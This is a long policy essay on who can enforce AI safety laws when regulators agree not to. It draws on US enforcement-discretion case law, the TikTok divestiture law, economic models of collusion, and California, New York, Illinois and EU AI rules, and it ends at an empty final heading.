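# Who can enforce AI safety rules when the company and the government agree not to

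## What it means for the regulator and the company to agree

In the United States, executive agencies usually enforce safety rules. A legislature passes a statute, an agency under the president or a governor fills in the details and looks for violations, and a company that breaks the rule pays a penalty or stops what it is doing. AI safety rules rely on the same arrangement, which only works if the agency wants the company to comply. If both would rather ignore the rule, neither has a reason to go to court, and the rule can lapse without being repealed. Whether it does then depends on outsiders: citizens, people suing on the government's behalf, state attorneys general, whistleblowers, shareholders, inspectors and judges.

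The legislature writes the rule, the company has to obey it, and the executive branch, meaning the president or governor and the agencies under them, enforces it. Consent is the executive's decision, open or tacit, to let a company depart from a rule. The legislature can respond by holding hearings, cutting an agency's budget or refusing to confirm its head, but it cannot bring an enforcement case itself. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), a dispute over immigration arrests, the Supreme Court majority repeated an older ruling that the Constitution entrusts lawsuits over breaches of federal law to the president and not to Congress. If Congress passes a new statute to compel enforcement, the president can veto it.

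### Forms of consent

The executive can consent in several ways, some of which leave much more of a record than others. It can make no rules, leaving a statute without the regulations it needs to have practical effect, or settle for voluntary commitments such as the White House Accord of September 2026. It can grant a formal exemption, which is signed and dated. It can leave a rule in place and decline to enforce it. It can also bring a case and settle for far less than the breach warranted, after which the company can say the case is closed.

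It can also try to end a case that a private plaintiff or an earlier administration began. The Justice Department tried to end a 2019 consent decree (a court-supervised settlement) over data that TikTok's predecessor, Musical.ly, had collected on children under 13. According to Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*, a federal judge in California refused to end the decree on the department's request alone, and the department had given him no information about why he should.

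None of these acts is corrupt in itself. Collusion is the narrower case in which the executive consents in exchange for a benefit to the official or the official's party, such as a donation or a future job. Often there is no trade. The official may simply think the rule is foolish, or that the product matters more to the country than the risk does. Regulatory capture is the process by which an industry comes to steer the agency that oversees it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a centralized AI regulator, concedes that this process "need not be a corrupt one". An agency that cannot pursue every breach also uses ordinary enforcement discretion to pick the worst, and the companies it passes over have no assurance that it will not pursue them later.

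Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a regulator's decision was bought, for example with a donation, or sincere. A letter promising no action reads the same either way, and only the people who agreed to it know the reason. An outside enforcer, meaning a person or body that can act on a breach without the consenting executive's permission, is therefore in a much better position if it has to prove only the breach and not the agency's motives.

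### May an elected executive decline to enforce?

There is a serious case for letting an elected executive decide how hard to enforce the law. No agency has the money to pursue every violation of every statute, so somebody must choose. The immigration statutes in *United States v. Texas*, for example, said that officials "shall" arrest certain noncitizens, but over the next 27 years all five administrations found that they lacked the resources and set priorities instead. A president who chooses badly answers to voters, while a judge or a private plaintiff does not. Circumstances also change faster than statutes. A test that made sense when Congress required it may be pointless two years later, and insisting on it would divert the agency's effort from a worse danger.

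The reply is that choosing which violations to pursue is different from cancelling the rule. To repeal a statute, a president has to persuade both chambers of Congress. A president can veto a bill, but two-thirds of each chamber can override the veto. If a president could cancel a statute by announcing that nobody will enforce it, the president would have a veto that Congress could not override, and could use it years after a law passed, even on laws that a predecessor had signed.

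The Supreme Court accepts this in principle. The majority in *United States v. Texas* denied that the executive has any "freestanding or general constitutional authority" to disregard statutes. The reply seems right where the executive abandons a rule altogether, and weaker where an agency chooses not to pursue one breach among thousands. This distinction is hard to apply to rules for the most advanced AI systems. Those rules may bind only a handful of developers, so choosing not to pursue one company's breach can come close to abandoning the rule.

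### Why courts rarely order enforcement

The leading case is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners on death row in Oklahoma and Texas asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to intervene because, they argued, the states planned to execute them with drugs it had never approved for that use. The FDA refused, and an appeals court found the refusal irrational. All nine Supreme Court justices voted to reverse that ruling. People normally challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which excludes decisions "committed to agency discretion by law". The Court held that judges should presume that a refusal to enforce is such a decision.

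Justice Rehnquist gave several reasons. An agency deciding whether to act has to weigh whether a violation occurred, whether it would win, whether the case fits its policies and whether the money would do more good elsewhere, and it knows these things better than a judge. Courts usually exist to check the use of coercive power against people's liberty or property, and an agency that does nothing isn't using that power. When an agency does act, its action gives a court something definite to examine. Deciding not to act also resembles a prosecutor's choice not to indict, which courts have long left to the executive.

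Congress can override the presumption by telling an agency when to act, because a court can then check whether the agency did. Rehnquist's example was a labor statute under which the secretary of labor "shall" investigate a union member's complaint about an election and, on finding probable cause, "shall" sue. In a footnote, he left open whether courts could review a general policy so extreme that the agency abdicates its duties. Justice Brennan, concurring, wrote that courts could still review a refusal to enforce that was bought with a bribe. Justice Marshall rejected the presumption. He would have reviewed the FDA's refusal like any other agency decision and upheld it, because the agency had given an adequate reason and nobody had offered evidence that the reason was false.

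Because of *Heckler*, an official and a company who want to avoid judicial review do best to stay quiet. A court can review a formal exemption. Even a refusal to make a rule is easier to challenge in court than a refusal to enforce one. The majority in *United States v. Texas* drew this distinction when it explained why Massachusetts had been able to challenge the denial of a rulemaking petition on greenhouse gases in 2007.

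*United States v. Texas* added an obstacle that plaintiffs face before the first. Texas and Louisiana sued over 2021 guidelines that told immigration officers whom to arrest first. A trial court found that the policy cost the states money and struck it down. The Supreme Court ended the suit for lack of standing, the injury that a plaintiff must show before a federal court will hear the case. Five justices relied on a 1973 precedent that a person has no legally recognized interest in the prosecution of somebody else, and held that losing money because the government failed to arrest a third party did not change that. Three more justices reached the same result because no available court order would have cured the states' injury, and one dissented. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits States’ Ability to Challenge Immigration Enforcement Policies* predicted that the ruling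 would affect state challenges to federal enforcement policy well beyond immigration.

In his majority opinion, Justice Kavanaugh listed situations in which the Court might rule differently. Congress might expressly authorize certain injured people to sue over weak enforcement and authorize courts to order more enforcement, though he warned in a footnote that such a statute could itself intrude on the president's powers. The executive might stop enforcing a statute entirely, or it might combine non-enforcement with a grant of legal benefits or status. Kavanaugh also distinguished the question of whether a court can hear the complaint, which the Court answered, from the question of whether the executive is obeying the law, which it did not.

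*Law Enforcement as Political Question* (2025), a law review article, traces the same tension through the Court's wider case law. The justices have called prosecutorial discretion "absolute" but have also insisted that agencies may not disregard their statutory duties. If courts hold back because the discretion really is absolute, no one else may enforce the law. If they hold back only because judges are badly placed to second-guess an agency's priorities, Congress can let others enforce it as well. Both decisions concerned suits against the government, so neither settled when a private person has a private right of action, meaning a statutory right to sue the company that broke the rule.

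### The TikTok law

In 2025 the executive branch openly agreed, in writing, to let companies break a law that the Supreme Court had just upheld. Congress had passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act in 2024, by 360 votes to 58 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate. The act required ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to give up control of the American business by January 19, 2025. After that date, app stores and hosting companies that kept the app running would owe $5,000 for each American user, or $850 billion for 170 million users. The president could extend the deadline once, by 90 days, after certifying to Congress that a sale was under way. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The TikTok ban that wasn’t*, argued that Congress had designed the act to depend as little as possible on the executive, since penalties that large should scare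 companies into obeying without being prompted.

The act worked for about twelve hours. The Supreme Court had rejected a free-speech challenge to it in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), two days before the deadline. The outgoing Biden administration had indicated that it would not enforce the law, as Techdirt's *SCOTUS* (2025) recorded. On January 19 Apple and Google removed the app, and the hosting companies Oracle and Akamai shut off their servers. Oracle and Akamai switched them back on that evening, apparently because the incoming president's team had given informal assurances, Rozenshtein wrote. On January 20 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to take no action for 75 days. Apple and Google did not restore the app until February, when they received a letter from the attorney general, Pamela Bondi. Trump issued more orders, and investors who later sued counted five extensions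 between January and September 2025, totaling more than 450 days. They alleged that the president never made the required certification, Net Influencer reported.

The letters did more than promise not to enforce the act. Ten companies received them, according to Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, which described the texts after they were released under the Freedom of Information Act. In the set dated April 5, 2025, the Justice Department's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025), Bondi told each company that it had "committed no violation of the Act". She reasoned that the act, properly read, does not infringe on the president's core powers over national security and foreign affairs. In the letters to Apple and Google, she added that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against them.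 The letters sent to Akamai, Amazon and Microsoft on the same date lack that sentence. The reporter Charlie Savage contrasted this with the Obama administration's "deferred action" for immigrants. Obama's officials had said they could revoke that policy and had never claimed that it made anyone's presence lawful.

Bondi wrote that only she, as attorney general, could investigate violations of the act and enforce it, and that the department would intervene in other people's lawsuits if necessary to protect that authority. Shareholders of the companies accumulating penalties might have had a claim against their directors. Almost no one else could sue, and Rozenshtein thought in June 2025 that the courts were unlikely to compel enforcement, because private plaintiffs generally cannot demand that someone else be prosecuted.

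In January 2026 a joint venture took over TikTok's American operations, with ByteDance keeping 19.9 percent, just under the act's 20 percent cap, according to CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban*. On March 5, fourteen months after the act's deadline, two software engineers, Zhaocheng Tan and Garrett Reid, petitioned the federal appeals court in Washington to declare the sale unlawful. They own shares in Alphabet and Meta, which compete with TikTok, and they said the deal had pushed those shares down, as Fox Business' *Trump, Bondi sued over TikTok deal that allegedly 'subverted' congressional authority* reported. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump* listed the case as ongoing in mid-2026. A fall in a competitor's share price is a rather indirect injury, but the petitioners are challenging a deal that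 the president approved, and an approval gives a court more to examine than inaction does.

A later administration could probably still collect the penalties. A general federal statute gives the government five years to sue for civil penalties, so claims that arose in January 2025 would last until January 2030, a year into the next presidential term. The companies could argue that they relied on official advice, but Rozenshtein noted that courts apply this defense narrowly, to unsophisticated defendants facing ambiguous laws. Akamai told investors in February 2025 that it had no assurance of escaping liability. Apple and Google are a less certain case because of their waiver. Bondi based it on her power to settle cases, but her letters mention nothing that either company gave up in return, which is unusual for a settlement. Lawfare called such promises legally shaky and a risky bet for the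 companies. The uncertainty also gives the White House leverage over the companies, since a president could threaten to revive such large penalties.

The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech executives sue Trump and Bondi over TikTok deal* reports that Michael Dell's investment firm has a stake in the new venture and that Dell financially backs one of the president's programs. Oracle, whose co-founder Larry Ellison is an ally of the president, owns 15 percent of the venture. These ties suggest collusion but do not prove it. The decision not to enforce the law may have had other causes, since the app was very popular and an administration of the other party had also declined to act.

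### What studies of industry influence can show

Research on the AI industry's influence relies mostly on such suggestive evidence. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society. They defined capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence, and they counted non-enforcement for particular companies among the possible outcomes. Agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems officials worry about, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and lobbying and other direct advocacy came up in 13. These are informed impressions from before the present administration. Wei and colleagues also left out bribes and private threats because they considered them less relevant in the United States, so the study offers little evidence on collusion.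 Capture also doesn't cover every case in which a regulator agrees not to enforce a rule, since an official who waives one out of personal conviction, without industry influence, has not been captured.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to disregard for existing law, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common category was attempts to shape public debate, followed by companies breaking laws or interpreting them contentiously. The count depends heavily on which articles are included. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection but in 3 percent of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. It also depends on judgment. Two people read each article, and before they discussed their differences, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles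 and had no mechanism in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not measure how much capture occurs or whether it changes what regulators do. Their study supports the claim that journalists report many routes by which companies and officials come to agree, but it cannot establish how often an agency has dropped a case because of one.

### Five conditions and a skipped test

Since outsiders can seldom prove why an agency held back, what counts is whether they can act on the breach. That takes five things at once:

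- **A binding rule.** The company must have broken a legal duty. A voluntary promise is usually not enough.
- **A right to act.** The law must let the outsider sue, investigate or take the matter to someone who can.
- **Information.** The outsider must learn of the breach and be able to prove it.
- **Freedom from the executive's veto.** The executive must not be able to stop the case, take it over or settle it away.
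- **A remedy that comes in time.** The order or penalty must arrive while it can still prevent the harm or deter the next company.

The TikTok law easily met two of these. The rule was binding, and anyone with a phone could see the breach. But Congress had given enforcement to one official, who promised to oppose anyone else who tried to enforce the law, and the investors sued only after the new owners had taken over.

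An AI safety rule could fare worse. Suppose Congress requires developers, before releasing each new model, to test whether it can carry out cyberattacks. A developer releases a model without the test. The agency in charge finds out before anyone has been harmed and writes to the developer that it will take no action.

A suit against the agency would probably fail. The prisoners in *Heckler* argued that the drug statute's prohibitions gave the court a standard to apply, and the justices answered that a prohibition addressed to companies is irrelevant to the agency's discretion over enforcing it. The duty to test is likewise addressed to the developer, and one letter to one company is hard to describe as a general policy of abdication. A plaintiff suing the developer would need a right to sue and, in federal court, an injury, which is hard to show when the complaint is that nobody knows what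 the model can do. Few people would hear of the omission, because users would have no way to notice a missing test and the agency's letter might sit in a file until someone asked for it. A suit may also come too late, because if the developer has published the model's weights, the numerical values needed to run it, no court order can recover the copies.

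## Why an outside enforcer makes a deal harder to keep

In the skipped test example, the agency's letter saves the developer the cost and delay of testing, and it lets the officials avoid a fight or please a president who wants the model released. Economists treat arrangements like this as a supervision problem, in which someone hires a supervisor to watch a worker, but the supervisor gains more by siding with the worker.

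*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) describes a hierarchy with three tiers. A principal wants a result, an agent does the work, and a supervisor learns things about the agent that the principal cannot observe. Tirole's examples include foremen and factory workers, as well as voters, governments and regulated firms. For AI rules, the principal is the legislature and the public it represents, the supervisor is the executive branch, and the agent is the developer.

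Suppose a worker makes parts and an engineer samples them for faults. If the owner can see every payment, he can easily get honest reports by paying the engineer a flat wage, so that lying brings the engineer nothing, and docking the worker's pay for each reported fault. But if the worker can do the engineer favors that the owner cannot see, both do better when the engineer reports few faults and the worker shares the savings. In Tirole's extreme case, where the owner observes nothing except delivery, the engineer's reports become worthless and the owner would be better off without an engineer.

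The favors are rarely cash, because cash is too easy to use as evidence. Tirole's examples include jobs for officials, votes, and a contractor's willingness to take the blame for the government's mistakes. A contractor that hires a former official can say it did so because the official was talented. No court will enforce such a bargain, so the parties usually keep it because they expect to deal with each other again. Tirole also explained why the supervisor tends to side with the agent. The agent knows what really happened, as a developer knows whether it ran the test, so it can tell whether the supervisor kept the bargain. The principal, like Congress, doesn't have that information and has a hard time telling whether the supervisor was loyal.

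Tirole's theory is about collusion, but an official who sincerely thinks the test is pointless needs no favor to agree to skip it. Congress still learns nothing from that official, and the developer is better off than under collusion because it gets the official's consent without giving anything in return.

In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), Laffont and Tirole applied the same approach to regulatory agencies. They concluded that an interest group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation, and measured that inefficiency by how much more the industry knows than Congress does. In the working-paper version, they rejected the view that the group willing to pay the most captures the agency. Under their theory, the best response to the threat of capture is to reduce what interest groups stand to gain or lose from regulation. A legislature can do this to a utility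 by letting it keep less of the profit from cutting its costs, which makes a friendly regulator less valuable to the utility. The legislature has much less control over what an AI developer earns by releasing a model two months early.

### The price of a deal

If a legislature cannot shrink the gain from a deal, it can try to raise the risk of making one. Suppose skipping the test saves the developer 100 and the agency has promised to do nothing, but an outside enforcer has a probability q of proving the breach and making the developer pay 400. The developer's expected gain from skipping the test is then 100 − 400q. This is zero at q = 0.25, and at any higher q a developer that cares only about expected profit would run the test.

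By the same formula, the developer would pay officials up to 100 for their letter if there were no outside enforcer. If there were one with a 0.1 chance of success, the developer would pay only up to 60, so an official who wants 70 for the risk of exposure would get no deal. A weak enforcer can therefore prevent a bargain that requires a large payment, but it makes no difference when the officials' consent costs the developer nothing.

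Additional enforcers help if they succeed or fail independently. If three enforcers each have a 0.1 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, just past the threshold. The developer could also try to bribe them. Landes and Posner observed in *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1974) that an offender would be reluctant to bribe one enforcer while any other remains free to bring a case, because the bribe would not give the offender absolute immunity. They made an exception for cases where the first enforcer may have a "corner" on the incriminating information, since a second enforcer is then unlikely to appear.

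That exception matters because the figure of 0.271 is correct only if the three enforcers have nothing important in common. Suppose all three need the same internal message recording the decision to skip the test. The message reaches outsiders one time in five, and each enforcer who has it wins half the time. Each enforcer alone still has a 0.1 chance of winning, but the chance that at least one of them wins is only 0.2 × (1 − 0.5³) = 0.175. Adding a hundred more enforcers could not raise it above 0.2. If the message gets out one time in ten and anyone who has it is sure to win, the chance is 0.1 whether there is one enforcer or three.

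| Outside enforcers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected penalty | Developer's expected gain from skipping the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.1 | 40 | 60 |
| Three, independent | 0.271 | 108.4 | −8.4 |
| Three who need the same message (gets out 1 time in 5, each then wins half the time) | 0.175 | 70 | 30 |
| Three who need the same message (gets out 1 time in 10, each then wins) | 0.1 | 40 | 60 |

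A shared statute has the same effect as a shared document. If three kinds of plaintiff rely on one law and a court throws it out, they all lose at once. A shared opponent can also have this effect. The attorney general had promised to intervene against anyone else who tried to enforce the TikTok law, so a second or third private plaintiff would have faced the same objection as the first. Counting the people who may enforce a rule can therefore overstate how well it is protected. An employee who saw the testing schedule and can sue under a state law adds more to q than several advocacy groups waiting for the same federal records.

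### Where the arithmetic fails for AI

The example assumes that the developer can pay. Landes and Posner assumed that a fine larger than an offender's total wealth deters no more than a fine equal to that wealth, because nobody can collect the rest. If the developer is worth only 200, the threshold doubles to 0.5. A model that helped someone shut down a power grid could cause losses many times the value of the company that built it, and liability for losses above that value would not deter the company any further.

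A penalty just for skipping a test is easier to make large enough, since it has to outweigh only what the developer saved. But the saving may be much more than the price of the test. If the test would have shown that the model was unfit for release, the developer gains all the revenue the model brings in by skipping it. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposes taking away a company's license or charter when an offense is so lucrative that no threat deters it. An executive branch that has consented to the breach is unlikely to do that. The closest an outsider could get is a court order against the release.

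Delay weakens the threat further. A penalty of 400 due in five years is worth about 199 today to a company that discounts the future at 15 percent a year, so the threshold is again about 0.5. The harm may also occur before the penalty is imposed. Deterrence works only if it changes the developer's decision beforehand, and a developer that underestimates q goes ahead anyway.

The hardest problem is that outsiders may never learn of the breach. They have to discover it before they can prove it, so q cannot exceed the chance of discovery. If that chance is one in twenty, the penalty would have to exceed 2,000 to outweigh a saving of 100, however many people have the right to sue. Landes and Posner pointed out that private lawsuits dominate in areas such as road accidents and broken contracts, where the victim knows what happened and usually who did it. Most crimes are easier to conceal, and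 governments generally reserve the power to prosecute them. A skipped test is more like a concealed crime, because it has no identifiable victim until something goes wrong.

Access to the agency's files may not solve this. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes a supervisor who misreports what it finds from one who takes a payment in advance to stop looking. In the first case, there may be a report that a lawsuit or leak can expose. In the second, the agency has nothing to disclose, so an outsider would have to get the evidence from the developer or its staff.

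### Giving outsiders the regulator's powers

Ayres and Braithwaite observe that an inspector who deals with the same company year after year can build a cooperative relationship with it, because each side can reward or punish the other next time. Repeated dealings also let the two explore a corrupt bargain at little risk. The book cites an earlier study of 96 Australian agencies, in which Grabosky and Braithwaite found that agencies were less inclined to prosecute if they regulated few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back repeatedly and recruited many of them from that industry. An agency that oversaw a handful of AI developers and hired its experts from them would fit this description. Rotating inspectors and narrowing their discretion reduce corruption, but they also make cooperation harder.

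Ayres and Braithwaite proposed keeping the close relationship between regulator and company but adding a third party, which they called tripartism. A public interest group would get all the information the regulator has, a seat at negotiations between the regulator and the company, and the same standing to sue or prosecute as the regulator. The group could punish the company directly, and it could also make trouble for a regulator who failed to punish a breach. Their simplest illustration is workplace safety. Elected union representatives accompany the inspector, attend the closing meeting, receive the report and later correspondence, and can pursue the case themselves if they think the inspector wrongly dropped it. Most Australian states had recently reformed their laws along these lines.

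Under such a scheme, a group in the skipped test example would have seen the agency's letter in draft and could have gone to court before the release. It would have had a right to act, information, and freedom from the executive's veto. A right to sue alone does not provide all three. The workplace suits this scheme better than AI does, because union members stand next to the dangerous machine and no user of an AI model is in a comparable position. Ayres and Braithwaite described their argument as purely theoretical and warned that tripartism fails where the weaker party has no power or information of its own. They wanted the state to pay for technical consultants. An AI group would need experts who could judge a cyberattack test, and developers could fairly object to giving the detailed results to organizations with poor security.

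### Paying outsiders to enforce

Another way to motivate outsiders is to pay them. *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposed letting private people and firms investigate and prosecute offenses. They would keep the whole fine if they won and pay the defendant's legal costs if they lost. The paper argues that this would discourage bribery. An official gains little personally from collecting a fine of 400, so a company can offer a smaller bribe that leaves them both better off. An enforcer who keeps the 400 has no reason to settle for less. England had a similar system for centuries, with no public prosecutors and bounties for convictions, and gradually abandoned it in the nineteenth century.

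Landes and Posner answered that private enforcers would do too much. If a breach does $40 of harm and enforcers catch one in ten, a fine of $400 makes the offender expect to pay for the harm. A fine that high lets the government spend little on detection, but it leads private enforcers to spend more. Competition among them pushes spending up until proving a $40 breach costs as much as $400. A public agency can leave such fines uncollected. The Internal Revenue Service had repeatedly told Congress that extra tax enforcement would bring in far more than it cost. Congress didn't provide the budget, and Landes and Posner thought it might have been right to refuse.

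They also defended agencies that choose not to enforce some violations. Legislators cannot foresee every case, so rules nearly always forbid some conduct that nobody meant to ban. Police ignore trivial traffic offenses, and building inspectors overlook violations of codes that would stop construction in cities if strictly enforced. A private enforcer will pursue any breach that pays. If the law requires a test before the release of each new model, a developer that corrects a small error and releases the result under a new name may have broken it. A sensible agency would overlook this, but someone working for a share of the penalty would still pursue it.

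Paying enforcers less than the full fine reduces excessive enforcement, but it makes bribery possible again. According to *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, Polinsky argued in 1980 that paid enforcers may also do too little, because strong deterrence would reduce their income.

The over-enforcement argument is persuasive about ordinary regulation, but Landes and Posner compared private enforcers with an ideal public agency. They said this did not establish a case for public enforcement in practice. When an agency has agreed to ignore a serious breach, the alternative to a private suit is no enforcement. They also conceded that discretion lets officials enforce the law more harshly against political opponents, which private enforcers would have no reason to do. The argument is strongest where the agency had a good reason to hold back. A judge can resolve some of those cases by refusing to apply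 a rule where the result would be absurd. Requiring the agency's approval before anyone sues would screen out more of them, but it would also restore the veto that outside enforcement is supposed to avoid.

### Who guards the outside enforcer

An advocacy group can sell out too, because it may want donations from the industry or its director may want a job there. Tirole made the same point about police units that investigate other police, and asked who would take care of the caretakers. If every untrustworthy guardian is given a guardian of its own, and that one can't be trusted either, the series never ends.

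Ayres and Braithwaite's answer was to open the position to rivals. They borrowed the idea from the economics of contestable markets, in which even a lone seller keeps prices down if a competitor could easily enter and take its customers. Groups would compete for the position, and people within each group would compete to represent it. A representative who went easy on a company would risk losing the position to a rival who accused them of it. This works only if the members of many groups can find out what deals the regulator has made, and Ayres and Braithwaite admitted that real competition would be hard to achieve. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objected that they had not taken the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough.

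Tripartism has a more specific weakness when the executive is a party to the deal. In its simplest version, either the state or a council of public interest groups selects the group that takes part. If the state selects, an administration that wanted to let a developer skip its tests could choose a group that shared its view, and rival groups could not take part. Letting the council choose would help. Letting any qualified group sue without being selected would also help, but it brings back the danger of too many suits.

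## Who may enforce the AI safety rules now in force

Each of the main AI safety laws leaves its largest penalties to a single public office, and none lets a qualified group sue. That office is the state attorney general in California, New York and Illinois, and the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, in the European Union. The US federal government has no comparable law, only a voluntary accord that six companies signed in September 2026.

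| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Who can seek the main penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | State attorney general only | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | State attorney general only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's frontier law | Takes effect January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | State attorney general only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
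| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Fines possible since August 2, 2026 | European Commission only | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord | Signed September 29, 2026 | Nobody | None |

### Three state laws

California acted first. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and signed a milder one a year later (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). That law, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack that does more than $1 billion in damage. With each new model, they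 must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days, and may not make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

SB 53 does not prescribe any particular test. In the skipped test example, the developer would violate the law only if its own framework had promised a test for cyberattacks, so a vague framework would leave the attorney general with little to enforce. A developer can also change its framework, and has 30 days to publish a material change and the reason for it. On a literal reading, it could drop the test, release the model the next day and publish its reasons three weeks later. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while government bodies check their claims.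 It lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California still faces.

Because developers must publish their frameworks and their reports on new models, anyone can compare the assessments a developer promised with those it reported, and an outsider might notice a missing test without a leak. The developer can redact both documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe what it removed and why. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

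The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small. A developer at the $500 million annual revenue threshold takes in that much every 18 hours, so skipping a test could easily save more than the penalty costs. The attorney general might count several violations in one episode, but the act does not explain how to count them, and nothing in it authorizes a court to halt a release. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million when they amended the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

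New York followed a similar course with its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. On March 27, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment that settled the act's final form (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explained that the amendment brought the act closer to California's and gave a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write rules. The New York Law Journal (2025) called the stakes "modest" and reported that Hochul had pushed for much lower penalties than the sponsors wanted.

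After a hearing, the new office can also impose its own fine of $1,000 a day on a developer for a missing or false disclosure statement, according to PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation. These statements cover business names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the office cannot fine a developer for skipping a safety test.

Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed the third law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. Its duties and penalties resemble New York's, but it is the first in the United States to require an annual independent audit of a developer's compliance, the law firm Wilson Sonsini noted. The act requires the auditor to describe any material departure from the rules, and the developer to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The report could reveal a skipped test, though perhaps a year after the release. Penalties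 go into a fund for the attorney general's compliance projects, which gives the office some financial reason to bring cases.

### What happens when the only enforcer agrees

A White House promise not to enforce federal law does not bind a state attorney general. In all three states, voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so the governor's consent would not be enough either. A developer that releases one model nationwide could face a suit unless all three attorneys general agreed not to bring one.

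Within each state, however, when only one office may enforce the law, that office can still agree not to. If California's attorney general decides that SB 53 is a bad law, or that suing a large local employer would hurt a campaign for governor, nobody else can collect the penalty. The legislatures chose this deliberately. Illinois lawmakers amended their bill to make clear that private citizens could not sue under it, the Daily Herald reported, and New York's act contains an equivalent bar. Defenders usually argue that one public office will apply a new and technical law more consistently than many private plaintiffs would. Landes and Posner's worry about over-enforcement supports that argument, but the argument assumes that the office is willing to enforce the law.

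California's law leaves a little more room for private suits. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalty, but the law has no general clause against private suits, as Wilson Sonsini pointed out, and it preserves remedies under other laws. One of those is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people who lost money or property through an unlawful business practice ask a court to stop it. The California Supreme Court has allowed such suits over breaches of statutes that private people cannot enforce directly. A customer or a rival might try this against an AI developer, but it is uncertain whether a court would accept the argument for SB 53, and few people lose money at the moment a company skips a test.

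The federal executive could also use contracts to limit California's law, because SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a federal agency signed a contract forbidding a developer to disclose anything about a model's cyberattack abilities, the developer could argue that it need not publish its assessment of them. Courts would have to decide how strict the conflict must be, but the word "strictly" suggests that a contract that merely makes compliance awkward would not be enough.

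Outsiders would struggle to discover such a clause. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, and the government developed a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged him to publish the framework and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. Nothing public shows that agreements under the framework displace any duty in SB 53, but secrecy makes this difficult to check.

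### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The administration prefers voluntary commitments to new rules. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that, at the Accord's presentation on September 29, 2026, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump signed the Accord with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX).

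According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies made four commitments:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
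- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The Accord set no dates, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in early December. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company that signs a contract with one by December 31 meets the hiring deadline regardless of how long the work takes or how good it is.

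If a company misses a deadline, it faces no penalty, and no official can order it to comply. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The Accord mentions that laws might follow one day.

### How a pledge can become enforceable

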